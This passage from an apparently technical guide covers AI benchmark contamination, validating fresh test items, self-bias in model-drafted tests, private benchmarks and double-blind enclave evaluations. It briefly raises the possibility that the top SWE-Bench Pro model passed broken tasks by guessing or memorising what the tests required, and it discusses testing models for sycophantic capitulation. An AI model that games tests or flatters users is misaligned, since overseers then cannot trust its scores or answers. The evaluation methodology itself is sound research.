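An evaluator who has only the target's answers can compare its accuracy on the public items with its accuracy on fresh items of the same kind. Here is an invented result for two models:

| Model | Public items | Fresh items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| B | 74% | 68% | 6 points |

If the fresh items are harder, both models should do worse on them. That could explain a fall of 6 points in each, but A's extra 12 points need another explanation. A may have seen more of the public items, or it may be weaker at something the fresh items require more often, such as long calculations. If B has also seen some of the public items, the 12 points measure only how much more A gained from exposure than B did.

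The difference could also be luck. With 200 items in each set, its 95% margin of error is about 12 points, and with 500 it is about 8. (The calculation treats the four scores as independent. The real margin is usually somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same items.)

Real models showed a similar pattern on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K. Opoku and Banahene report that some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others did about as well as on GSM8K.

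To find out how much of a fall comes from the items themselves, the evaluator needs a control. Xiao and Cheng show why. When someone reworded HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending of a text, even models without known exposure lost about 21 points, because the new versions were harder for everyone. Opoku and Banahene use a control bank of questions that have never been public. They rewrite these in the same way as the public ones and measure how much accuracy changes. The exposure effect then lies between

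lowest = lower limit of the target's fall − upper limit of the control's fall − ρ

and

highest = upper limit of the target's fall − lower limit of the control's fall + ρ,

where ρ (here an allowance, and not an error correlation) covers remaining differences between the control bank and the benchmark. Suppose A's fall lies between 12 and 24 points, the fall on the controls lies between 0 and 5, and the evaluator sets ρ at 2. Exposure then added between 12 − 5 − 2 = 5 and 24 − 0 + 2 = 26 points. The range is wide, but it excludes zero.

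Rewriting public items takes less work than inventing new ones, but comparing scores on the original and rewritten items misses most of the effect of exposure. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, exposure added 25 points on the original wording and 19 on wordings the models had never seen. The comparison would show only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the gain (95% interval, 50% to 113%). Their audit of five open models found no advantage for the public wording of GSM8K or ARC, a set of science questions. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen these datasets, because the rule they had set for claiming exposure would catch a 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

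Reddy M and Karmakar also reworded 100 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points with a plain paraphrase and by 7.0 points when the new version described things without naming them. (Another table in the paper implies a fall of 11.5 points for the second kind.) They didn't control for difficulty. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, so it may have made the questions easier for itself and harder for the other models.

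### The case for reuse

Old and new test items often rank models in nearly the same order. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models on original, reworded and newly written items from four benchmarks. The rank correlation with the original items was 0.997 for the reworded items and 0.972 for the newly written ones. The second figure is better evidence, because a model that has seen the original items may keep most of its advantage when they are reworded. For 47 models, a correlation of 0.972 is equivalent to every model moving by about three places.

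The result was less stable on single benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the correlation with the new items was 0.862, equivalent to models moving about seven places. Using different items always adds some noise, and the data can't show how much of the movement came from exposure. On GSM8K, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat stood out. Relative to the typical model, it did 16.4 points better on the public items than on the reworded ones, and 6.1 points better than on the new ones.

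The 47 models are older ones, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and differ widely in ability. Exposure to a dataset rarely reverses a 30-point gap. Xiao and Cheng's findings therefore support using public datasets to tell strong models from weak ones, but give little support for using them to decide which of two leading models, 2 points apart, is better.

Models can also lose the advantage of having seen a benchmark as they train on other text. Bordt and colleagues added benchmark questions to a small model's training data, then continued training on new text. After the model had trained on five times the amount of text usually recommended for its size, even questions it had seen 144 times gave it no detectable advantage. In OLMo-7B, four copies of each question raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After another 13% of the remaining training time, that gain had fallen to about 2 points.

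This is reassuring about a stray copy early in training, but less so about popular benchmarks. People keep reposting those, and Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training. Forgetting also requires further training on new text. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which comes near the end of training, so the model had little time left to forget them.

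Public datasets also have practical advantages, including that anyone can rerun a test and check the result. Al-Lawati and colleagues, who want to protect benchmarks from contamination, acknowledge that private test sets make independent verification harder and that constantly changing ones make progress hard to track over the years.

For some uses, exposure does not matter. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which many passengers will ask for the price of a monthly pass. The chatbot has to get this right whether or not the question was in its training data, so leaving the question out to avoid contamination would make the test less realistic. Talwar proves that when test items may have been exposed and an evaluator sees only the model's answers, the evaluator can estimate the model's true accuracy only if a small number of distinct queries make up nearly all of its use.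 In that case, a memorised answer is as useful as any other because users will ask the same question.

Few general chatbots meet this condition. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, but most prompts still fall outside them. Two prompts for the same task can also differ completely, so a model that has memorised how to edit one letter may not be able to edit another.

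### When reuse is defensible

Reusing a public dataset is safest when prior exposure affects both sides of a comparison equally. An evaluator can use one to test two prompts on the same model, because the model's training data is the same both times. Comparing two versions of a model is less safe, since the newer version's additional training may have included the items.

A low score on a public dataset is also informative, because exposure normally raises scores. If the items are sound, a model that fails a well-known test is unlikely to have been underrated. A high score is weaker evidence because exposure may have contributed to it. To check whether exposure could explain a model's lead, the evaluator can put pessimistic values into c(m − a) and compare the result with the lead. If the model could have seen half of the test and gained 35 points on those items, exposure might account for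 17.5 points, which is enough to explain a lead of 10 but not all of a lead of 25.

Anyone who wants to replicate a published result has to use the same items. Public data is also adequate for trying out a judge prompt or finding bugs in a parser before the real evaluation.

To estimate how often a model succeeds or misbehaves in use, or to rank models of similar ability from different developers, an evaluator needs at least a small set of fresh items in addition to the public dataset. Bean and colleagues recommend new datasets over reused ones, and advise anyone who adapts an old benchmark to report results on both versions.

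## Write fresh test items and check that they are valid

Fresh items are ones that cannot have been in the target model's training data. Experts can write them, a program can fill in templates, a language model can draft them, or the evaluator can collect material published after the target's training ended. A model can now draft an item for less than a dollar, but checking it costs far more. Even a set that no model has seen can contain wrong answers or measure the wrong thing.

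### Four ways to get fresh items

| Method | Cost per item | Control over the content | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the items | Hours of skilled work | High | Experts may rework problems they know from public sources |
| The evaluator collects new material | Low | Low, because it depends on what people publish | New text can copy old text, and nobody designed it as a test |
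| A program fills in templates | Almost nothing once the template exists | Very high | The items are alike, so a target can learn the pattern |
| A language model drafts the items | Cents, plus the checking | Medium | Wrong answers, old questions in new words, an advantage for related models |

For OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the solutions. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive. A newer example is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark for which maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria.

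Tan and colleagues collected 7,000 new texts for their July 2026 test, 500 in each of 14 categories such as news, fiction and Python code, and removed near-duplicates. The test measures how well a model predicts the texts, so it needs no questions or answer key. Gemma-4-31B predicts them well enough to compress them to 6.0% of their original size. To test how a model treats users, an evaluator still has to turn the texts into test situations, which takes most of the effort. The texts also stop being fresh for any model trained after July 2026.

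Templates suit tasks with a fixed structure. In the café scenario, a program could vary the business, the savings and the cost the man forgot, and the evaluator would know the flaw in every version. But a target that has learned to look for a missing cost would pass every version. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of invented patient records, uses a mixed method in which the correct answers stay fixed and a language model writes the text of the records.

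Benchmark builders already often use language models to draft test items. Bean and colleagues found model-generated data in 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol carries out every stage of building a set of scientific tasks.

### CoEval and the limits of an overlap test

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a tool that builds a test from a one-line description of a task. A model lists the attributes that should vary between items, writes a rubric and drafts an item for each chosen combination. The models under comparison answer the items, and judges from several companies score the answers. For a test on drug interactions, the attributes were severity (four levels), mechanism (two) and type of patient (four), which gives 32 combinations. A test of 40 items can cover every combination at least once, including cases that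 random drafting might miss.

To show why fresh items matter, the researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 200 public science questions from the SciQ dataset. They then compared it with GPT-4o-mini on those questions and on 100 others.

| Model | The 200 questions | 100 other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before the training | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after the training | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
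| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.035 |

The small model beat GPT-4o-mini on the 200 questions it had memorised but did worse than GPT-4o-mini on the others. The untrained copy, which serves as a control, shows that the 200 questions were somewhat easier to begin with. Subtracting the untrained copy's score difference between the two sets of questions from the trained model's leaves about 0.16, which the researchers attribute to memorisation.

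The reversal in the table is uncertain, because a difference of 7 points on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points. The experiment shows that the small model's lead disappeared, but not that GPT-4o-mini was ahead. Training also raised the small model's accuracy on the other questions by 21 points, which is more than the memorisation effect, perhaps because the model learned the expected form of the answers. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o-mini got 96.9% on a mix of SciQ and similar questions, so the scoring here may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. The 100 questions also appear to come from SciQ itself. If so, the experiment supports using unseen items in general but doesn't test the ones CoEval drafts.

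Apartsin and Aperstein checked 400 generated items for overlap with 491 items from five public datasets and found no shared sequence of 13 words. But 491 items are a tiny part of a model's training data, and an item can pass this test and still be a reworded old question. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed almost all reworded duplicates.

A drafting model also draws on its training data. One of CoEval's published examples is a question about the diagnosis of a 62-year-old man with breathlessness, raised pressure in the neck veins and a third heart sound. The wording may be new, but the case is textbook heart failure, and any large model's training data includes many like it. Apartsin and Aperstein call their items contamination-free, yet they concede that an overlap test cannot establish what was in a model's training data.

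### FLAME: write the solution first

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues put more effort into getting the answers right in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). Their tool, FLAME, drafts multiple-choice problems from textbooks chosen by an expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a chapter and writes a solution as a chain of steps, each of which applies a concept from the chapter. It then writes the question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks that every step is correct, that the answer follows from the steps and that the other options are wrong. If a problem fails, Gemini repairs it and Claude repeats the checks. Checking a finished chain is easier than solving the problem, so the verifier is less likely to make a mistake.

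The tool produced 1,854 problems for $515, or 28 cents each. Experts then solved a random tenth of them. They also solved a sample of the problems on which Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had been marked wrong, because an error in the answer key can make a correct answer look like a mistake.

| Subject | Problems | Wrong keys in the random sample | Wrong keys where a strong model "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
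| Machine learning | 970 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 685 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 199 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. For 3 errors in 100 problems, the 95% interval is 0.6% to 8.5%. That range includes the error rates Islam and colleagues cite for two older human-written datasets, 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. Over all three subjects, the rate is 3 in 202, or 1.5%, with an upper limit of about 4%. If a sample of n problems contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 14% for 22 problems.

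The second sample can miss problems with wrong answers, because the same two models drafted the problems, verified them, and picked out the suspicious ones. If both models reached the same wrong answer, both would appear to solve the problem, and the expert would never see it. An evaluator who copies this method should use a model from a third family to flag problems for review.

The experts read only 290 problems, which took them 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per problem. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $5,900, more than eleven times the cost of generating the whole set.

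Islam and colleagues also gave three frontier models the test that Reddy M and Karmakar used on MMLU, in which a model has to restore a hidden wrong option. The models saw only the options before the hidden one. The researchers used only questions with short or mathematical options, so that it was fair to require an exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on the FLAME problems than on three public datasets.

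The new problems provide a control that Reddy M and Karmakar's test lacked, because they show how often a model can guess an option it has never seen, for instance when the options form a sequence. The control is imperfect, since the public datasets may have more predictable options. Even Gemini, which drafted the problems, rarely restored its own wrong options, which is reassuring. But the test checks only the wording of a wrong option, so it would not detect a familiar problem with new options.

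### Wrong answers and missed skills

Errors in the answer key affect some targets more than others. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a weaker one that shares the mistakes may score higher. In a test of flattery, an error can cause good behaviour to be marked as bad. Suppose an item tests whether the target gives up a correct answer when the user objects. If the user's objection is right, the judge will mark a target as a flatterer for correctly changing its mind.

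A drafted item can also have a correct answer but fail to test the intended skill. When Islam and colleagues asked for easy and medium problems, they mostly got requests for definitions, so they kept only the hard problems. Items written by people have the same problem when an evaluator takes them from another setting. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

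Some drafted items make no sense. Another of CoEval's published examples concerns a pregnant woman who takes lamotrigine for bipolar disorder together with oral contraceptives. The interaction between these drugs is real, but a pregnant woman has no reason to take contraceptives. The drafting model produced this item because it had to combine "pregnancy" with a moderate interaction of a certain kind. Apartsin and Aperstein present the item as specific and realistic, but a pharmacist would have quickly rejected it.

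Adding more model judges may not catch such faults. In *AutoSciBench*, two model judges gave the generated benchmarks higher average quality scores than human-curated benchmarks in every scientific field. The judges largely agreed on which tasks were better, and *AutoSciBench* treats this agreement as support for the scores. But the judges would also agree if they both favored the way models write.

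### Do models do better on items from their own family?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, with answer keys, and then take one another's tests. Because the tests differed in difficulty, they compared relative scores:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a test written by people.

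Suppose the average model gets 60% on both tests. A model that gets 66% on the human test and 72% on the test it wrote has relative scores of 1.10 and 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10. The average self-bias in the study was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language.

Most of this came from wrong answer keys. In an invented example, a model writes 200 questions and gets 20 of the keys wrong. When it takes the test, it repeats 15 of those mistakes and gets credit for them. A rival model answers all 20 correctly and gets no credit for them. If both solve 150 of the other 180 questions, the model that wrote the test scores 82.5% and the rival 75%, although the rival is the better model.

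Yuan and colleagues measured this effect separately from two others. In mathematics, wrong answer keys added 0.092, the choice of topics 0.025 and the style of the questions 0.021. These sum to more than 0.103, so they must overlap. The researchers also used another model, o3-mini, in place of people for some of the measurements. Still, wrong keys were by far the largest part in both subjects. As a remedy, the researchers had the models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and correct their keys using one another's answers. They also gave less weight to tests that disagreed with the rest. The correlation between results on the generated tests and on human ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

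A model gains a larger advantage on a test it wrote if it also judges the answers. In the translation tests of Xu and colleagues, when an independent program scored the translations, three models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on texts they had written than on texts from the others. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, its advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 places. Models also wrote texts that were easier to translate if they had to supply a translation at the same time. A model that must provide the answer probably avoids questions it can't answer, which makes the test too easy for it.

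Studies from 2026 disagree about how large the advantage is. Some of the disagreement comes from the way they measure it. The researchers behind *OenoBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about wine, subtract a model's accuracy on other families' questions from its accuracy on its own family's. But Google's questions were harder for every model, so this measure would show a disadvantage for Google's models even if there were none. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, which looks like a real advantage. A better measure takes out the difficulty:

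family advantage = (accuracy on own family's items − accuracy on other items) − (the same difference for unrelated models).

If a target model gets 80% on items written by its own family and 70% on the rest, while unrelated models get 74% and 70%, the advantage is 10 − 4 = 6 points. *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about motives, makes a similar comparison. Models from the families that helped build it led by 5.9 points overall. Their lead was only 0.8 points larger on model-written tasks than on the others (95% interval, −0.4 to 2.0), so they were apparently just better models.

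An average can hide large effects on single models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents that use outside tools, the mean difference between models' success rates on tasks from their own family and on other tasks was only half a point. But glm-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, while minimax-m3 did 19 points worse on its own family's tasks than on the rest. Without the tasks from its own family, glm-5.1 falls from a clear second place to a tie for third. These figures aren't adjusted for task difficulty either, and part of the differences must be due to chance.

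The *Synthetic Hospital* result fits the finding that the answer keys matter most. Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote the records, and the researchers then had GPT-5.3 rewrite some of them without changing the correct answers. The ranking of four models, including both writers, stayed essentially the same. Four models are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result suggests that a model gains little from its own writing style if it didn't also set the correct answers. *RankJudge* gives reason for caution, because both writers it tested ranked much higher on conversations they had written themselves.

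An evaluator should use models from at least two families to draft the test items, and have someone outside those families check the answer keys. If a model from one of those families then ranks first, its lead should also hold on the items its own family did not draft.

### SWE-Bench Pro: less exposed and still broken

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified on February 23, 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The newer benchmark also takes its tasks from the history of real software projects, but the tasks are longer. It seemed less exposed because no model OpenAI probed could reproduce a complete original fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that by April, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 already carried a note about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro.

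OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, five months after the original advice. The audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the hidden tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of these followed:

- AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests, several times over. A researcher then read their summaries and decided. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
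- Five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task. They first formed their own view from the task itself and then saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. But the engineers knew that every task they reviewed was under suspicion, which may have made them stricter. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

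The faults lower some scores and raise others. Some tests check for details that are missing from the instructions, so they reject good solutions. Some instructions leave out requirements or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so they accept incomplete solutions. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too lenient or because it had guessed or memorised what the tests required.

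OpenAI attributes the problem to where the tasks come from. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution. Tasks collected from real work are realistic, but someone has to turn them into fair tests, and searching for memorised answers won't show whether the tests are fair.

### New items break the comparison with old results

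Even a sound new test set has a disadvantage, because its scores mean something different from the old set's. Cognition published results for the same six models on two versions of FrontierCode.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
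| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

Scores fall by 9 to 26 points, so no single conversion could turn the old scores into new ones. SWE-2 drops from third place to last. The new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, and the grading is stricter, so we can't tell from the table whether any model had also benefited from exposure to the older tasks.

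An evaluator who changes the items should run the old targets on the new set while those targets are still available. If that isn't possible, the new set should include anchor items, which are questions carried over unchanged from the old set. Anchor items link the two sets as long as the items have stayed private.

### A set of 200 items, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants 200 items to measure how often a target gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

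1. Specify the behaviour and the mix. The specification says what counts (the target abandons a correct answer) and what doesn't (it politely repeats the answer, or admits real uncertainty). Five subjects, two kinds of objection (bare insistence or a false argument) and two levels of stakes make 20 combinations, with 10 items for each.
2. Draft with two model families, if possible ones that have no model among the targets. Each writes seven items per combination, 280 in all, and works out the answer before the question. Then each answers the other's questions without seeing the key, and a person settles every disagreement.
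3. Remove near-duplicates. There are 39,060 pairs among 280 items, so a program ranks them by similarity of meaning and a person reads the closest ones. Two versions of one question count as two items but provide little more information than one. From what is left, the evaluator keeps five items per combination from each family.
4. Have an expert check a random 60 of the 200, which takes about 24 hours at FLAME's pace. The expert solves each question without the key, then decides whether the user's objection is really wrong and whether the item tests the intended behaviour. With two or more bad items, the expert checks the other 140 as well.
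5. Compare the difficulty with anchor items. Three models unrelated to the drafting families answer the new items and 50 anchors from an earlier private set. If they give in on 30% of the anchors and 50% of the new items, the new set is harder, and its rates can't continue the old series.
6. Run a pilot. Three models answer 40 items, two from each combination, and someone reads all 120 conversations. Items that every model passes or fails deserve a second look, as do questions that a model misread. The evaluator rechecks any item that changes.

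Removing duplicates comes before the expert review because it is cheap and saves the expert from reading the same question twice.

The rule in the fourth step reliably rejects sets with many bad items but can accept sets with a few. If 10% of the 200 items are bad, a sample of 60 contains at most one of them, and the set is accepted, less than 1% of the time. If 5% are bad, the set is accepted 14% of the time, and if 2% are bad, 65% of the time. An evaluator who needs a cleaner set than this rule ensures has to review all 200 items, which takes about 80 hours.

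### What 200 items can show

The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a rate of 30% on 200 items, this is 1.96 × √(0.21/200), or 6.4 points either way.

| Measured rate | 100 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5.9 points | ±4.2 points | ±2.1 points |
| 30% | ±9.0 points | ±6.4 points | ±3.2 points |
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±6.9 points | ±3.5 points |

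Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Adding more items drafted in the same way doesn't reduce the share with wrong answer keys.

Results for parts of the set are much less certain. A single combination has 10 items and a margin of about 28 points, so the combinations are useful for coverage but not for separate scores. Each drafting family supplies 100 items, and the difference between a target's rates on the two halves has a margin of nearly 13 points, which is too wide to detect a family advantage of 6 points. In *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote 300 items from the same 100 source texts. GPT-6-sol, which is related to neither, scored 4.7 points higher on Qwen's items, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 10.3. Balancing the two families is therefore more reliable than trying to measure the advantage and subtract it.

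Comparing two targets on the same items is more precise than comparing them on separate samples. If they behave differently on 40 of the 200 items, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is about 6 points, compared with 9 for separate samples. The evaluator would need about 430 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points between two targets that disagree this often. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty of this kind or a statistical test.

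## Keep test items private and the results checkable

Test items soon stop being fresh after they are published. Keeping them private keeps them fresh longer, but outsiders then can't check whether the answer key is right or whether the test measures what its makers say it does. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to hide, from whom and for how long, and what to publish so that others can still check the result.

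### Who sees the items during a test

Keeping test items off the web isn't enough, because testing a model through a company's API sends that company every question. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with a school exam, from which pupils remember few questions. A provider can log every question word for word.

Providers can promise not to keep test prompts. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that such promises and contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that prompts could still slip into training data by accident, which the evaluator has no way to check.

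Using a judge model from another company exposes the test items to a second company. That company also sees more than the target's does, because a judge needs the rubric and often the correct answer. An evaluator who drafts items with two commercial models, tests four targets and uses two judges, all from different companies, shows items to eight companies before publishing anything. If the evaluator drafts and judges with open models on their own computers instead, only the four companies that make the targets see the items.

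Holding some items back can show whether exposure to those four mattered. Suppose the evaluator splits 200 items at random, sends a company 100 of them this year, and sends all 200 when the company releases its next model. If the new model does much better on the old 100 than on the 100 the company hadn't received before, it has probably learned from the old items. At rates around 30%, this difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the method can detect only large effects.

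### Five ways to protect the items

| Arrangement | Whom others must trust, and for what | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Private set with a few public samples | The curator, for sound items and honest scoring; every company that receives items, for not training on them | The samples and the published method |
| Scheduled replacement | The same parties, but only until an item retires | Retired items |
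| Published recipe, private items | The curator, for having followed the recipe; developers, for not training on items made with it | The result on new items made with the same recipe |
| Hybrid (private content, public design) | The curator, for items that match the design; every company that receives items | What the test should measure, and the evidence that it does |
| Data that models can use but not learn from | The curator, for correct encoding; developers, for not decoding the text | The result, by running the encoded test again |

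*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a private test set and publishes a few samples. In one of its tasks, models decide whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences, checked one another's work and kept the sentences that were hardest for leading models. The best model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

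The low score may well mean that models are poor at grammar, but keeping the items that models fail also collects labelling mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and a model judges 90% of sentences correctly. It fails 9.5% of all items through its own mistakes and another 4.5% because the label is wrong, so about a third of its failures are labelling errors. The linguists' cross-checks make such errors less likely, but a reader can't confirm that the labels are right from a few sentences chosen as illustrations. A random sample would be more informative. If 30 items drawn at random were all sound, the share of bad items in the set would probably be below 10%.

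In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also object that selecting items that models fail penalises the particular models used in the selection. If two models each solve half of all tasks and the curator keeps only the tasks that the first one fails, the first scores zero, while the second may still solve many of them. They also criticise private benchmarks for leaving one curator in control of access, updates and scoring.

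Keeping test items private also doesn't stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and reporting the best. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good variants take a test with a standard error of 3 points, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. A curator can limit the number of entries or publish every entry's score.

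#### Replace items on a schedule

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a benchmark that retires and replaces a fixed share of its items every round. Retired items can become public but never count towards new scores. The organizers also publish a hash of every item and answer in advance. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the code, and the code doesn't reveal the text. Once a retired item is public, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that nobody altered the item after the test.

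A hash doesn't show that the item was any good or that nobody had seen it. It can also reveal short items made from a template, because a developer can generate likely versions and hash each one until a hash matches. Adding a long random string to each item before hashing prevents this, as long as the curator reveals the string only when retiring the item.

Replacing 50 of 200 items each quarter takes 200 new items a year, or about 80 hours of expert checking at FLAME's pace. The 150 items that stay each quarter can serve as anchor items. The evaluator should publish the retired items together with the saved answers and verdicts, so that outsiders can check an old score after the target is no longer available.

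#### Publish the recipe

An evaluator can publish the instructions for making test items instead of the items themselves. For Bloom, this means publishing the seed configuration, which contains the behaviour description, any example transcripts, and the models and settings for each role. Others can then generate new items and check whether they get a similar result.

Such a rerun tests the method but can't reveal mistakes in the original items. The two results will also differ by chance, and with 200 items in each set and rates around 30%, a gap of up to 9 points would not be unusual. Developers can also train on thousands of items made with the recipe, which could raise scores even on unseen items, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

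If a program generates the test items by filling in templates, anyone who has the program and its random seed can reproduce the exact items, so the seed has to stay as private as the items.

#### Hide the content and publish the design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) and design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They want the content private and the design public, as with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The SAT's owner keeps current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Scale AI hides the data and most of the design of its SEAL leaderboards, while Stanford publishes both for its HELM benchmark.

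Private AI tests would benefit from more evidence like the SAT's. For a flattery test, a study could compare how often the model flatters users in the test with how often it does so in real conversations.

The proposal is less clear about scoring. It treats the decision rule and scoring thresholds as private, but elsewhere it lists scoring criteria among the things that need to be transparent. With an LLM judge, the rubric and the cut-off should be public, even though developers may then train their models to score well on the rubric, because a rate is close to meaningless when the cut-off is unknown.

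A public body can also keep the test items private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long kept the images for its face recognition tests secret from the companies that take part. Its new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation lets developers volunteer models for tests on hidden data, starting with image analysis.

#### Release data that models cannot learn from

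Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest publishing items in a form that a model can answer but not train on. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, the model needs only these stored numbers and the state of the last token in the second-to-last layer. Training requires the tokens themselves. For each item, the curator would therefore release

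(K and V for every token in all L layers, h, Y),

where K and V are the keys and values, h is the state of the last token and Y is the correct answer in plain text. The question's text would stay private. Because every model has its own internal numbers, the curator would encode the items for one widely used anchor model, and developers would translate them for theirs.

The researchers require that the text be impractical to recover, that a model answer roughly as if it had read the text, and that both properties still hold after translation to another model.

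The first two conditions conflict, because a model that can answer as if it had read the question can also follow an added instruction to repeat it. The first layer is even easier to decode, since in a standard model its values depend only on the token. Anyone with the anchor model's weights can calculate these values for the whole vocabulary and look up each token. The format would keep questions out of carelessly scraped training data, but it wouldn't stop a developer who wanted the text from recovering it.

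Translation is another risk. If it loses information, models that resemble the anchor will score better than equally good models that don't.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced two tests in which the developer could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been generally available for a year.

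The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one of them with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

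OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the role of the nonprofit, which makes the software connecting the two sides. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried the same approach, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2.

#### How the enclave works

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

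1. The evaluator can write its code against a mock version of the model.
2. Both sides ask the enclave for a hash of the software it is running, signed with a key that derives from secrets in the chip. They check that this is the software they agreed on. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and its own code.
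4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but these may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The fourth step saves the evaluator from having to read all of the developer's code to be sure that it doesn't copy the prompts. With the approved list, the evaluator can accept code it cannot read, because that code cannot send anything.

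#### What the pilot measured

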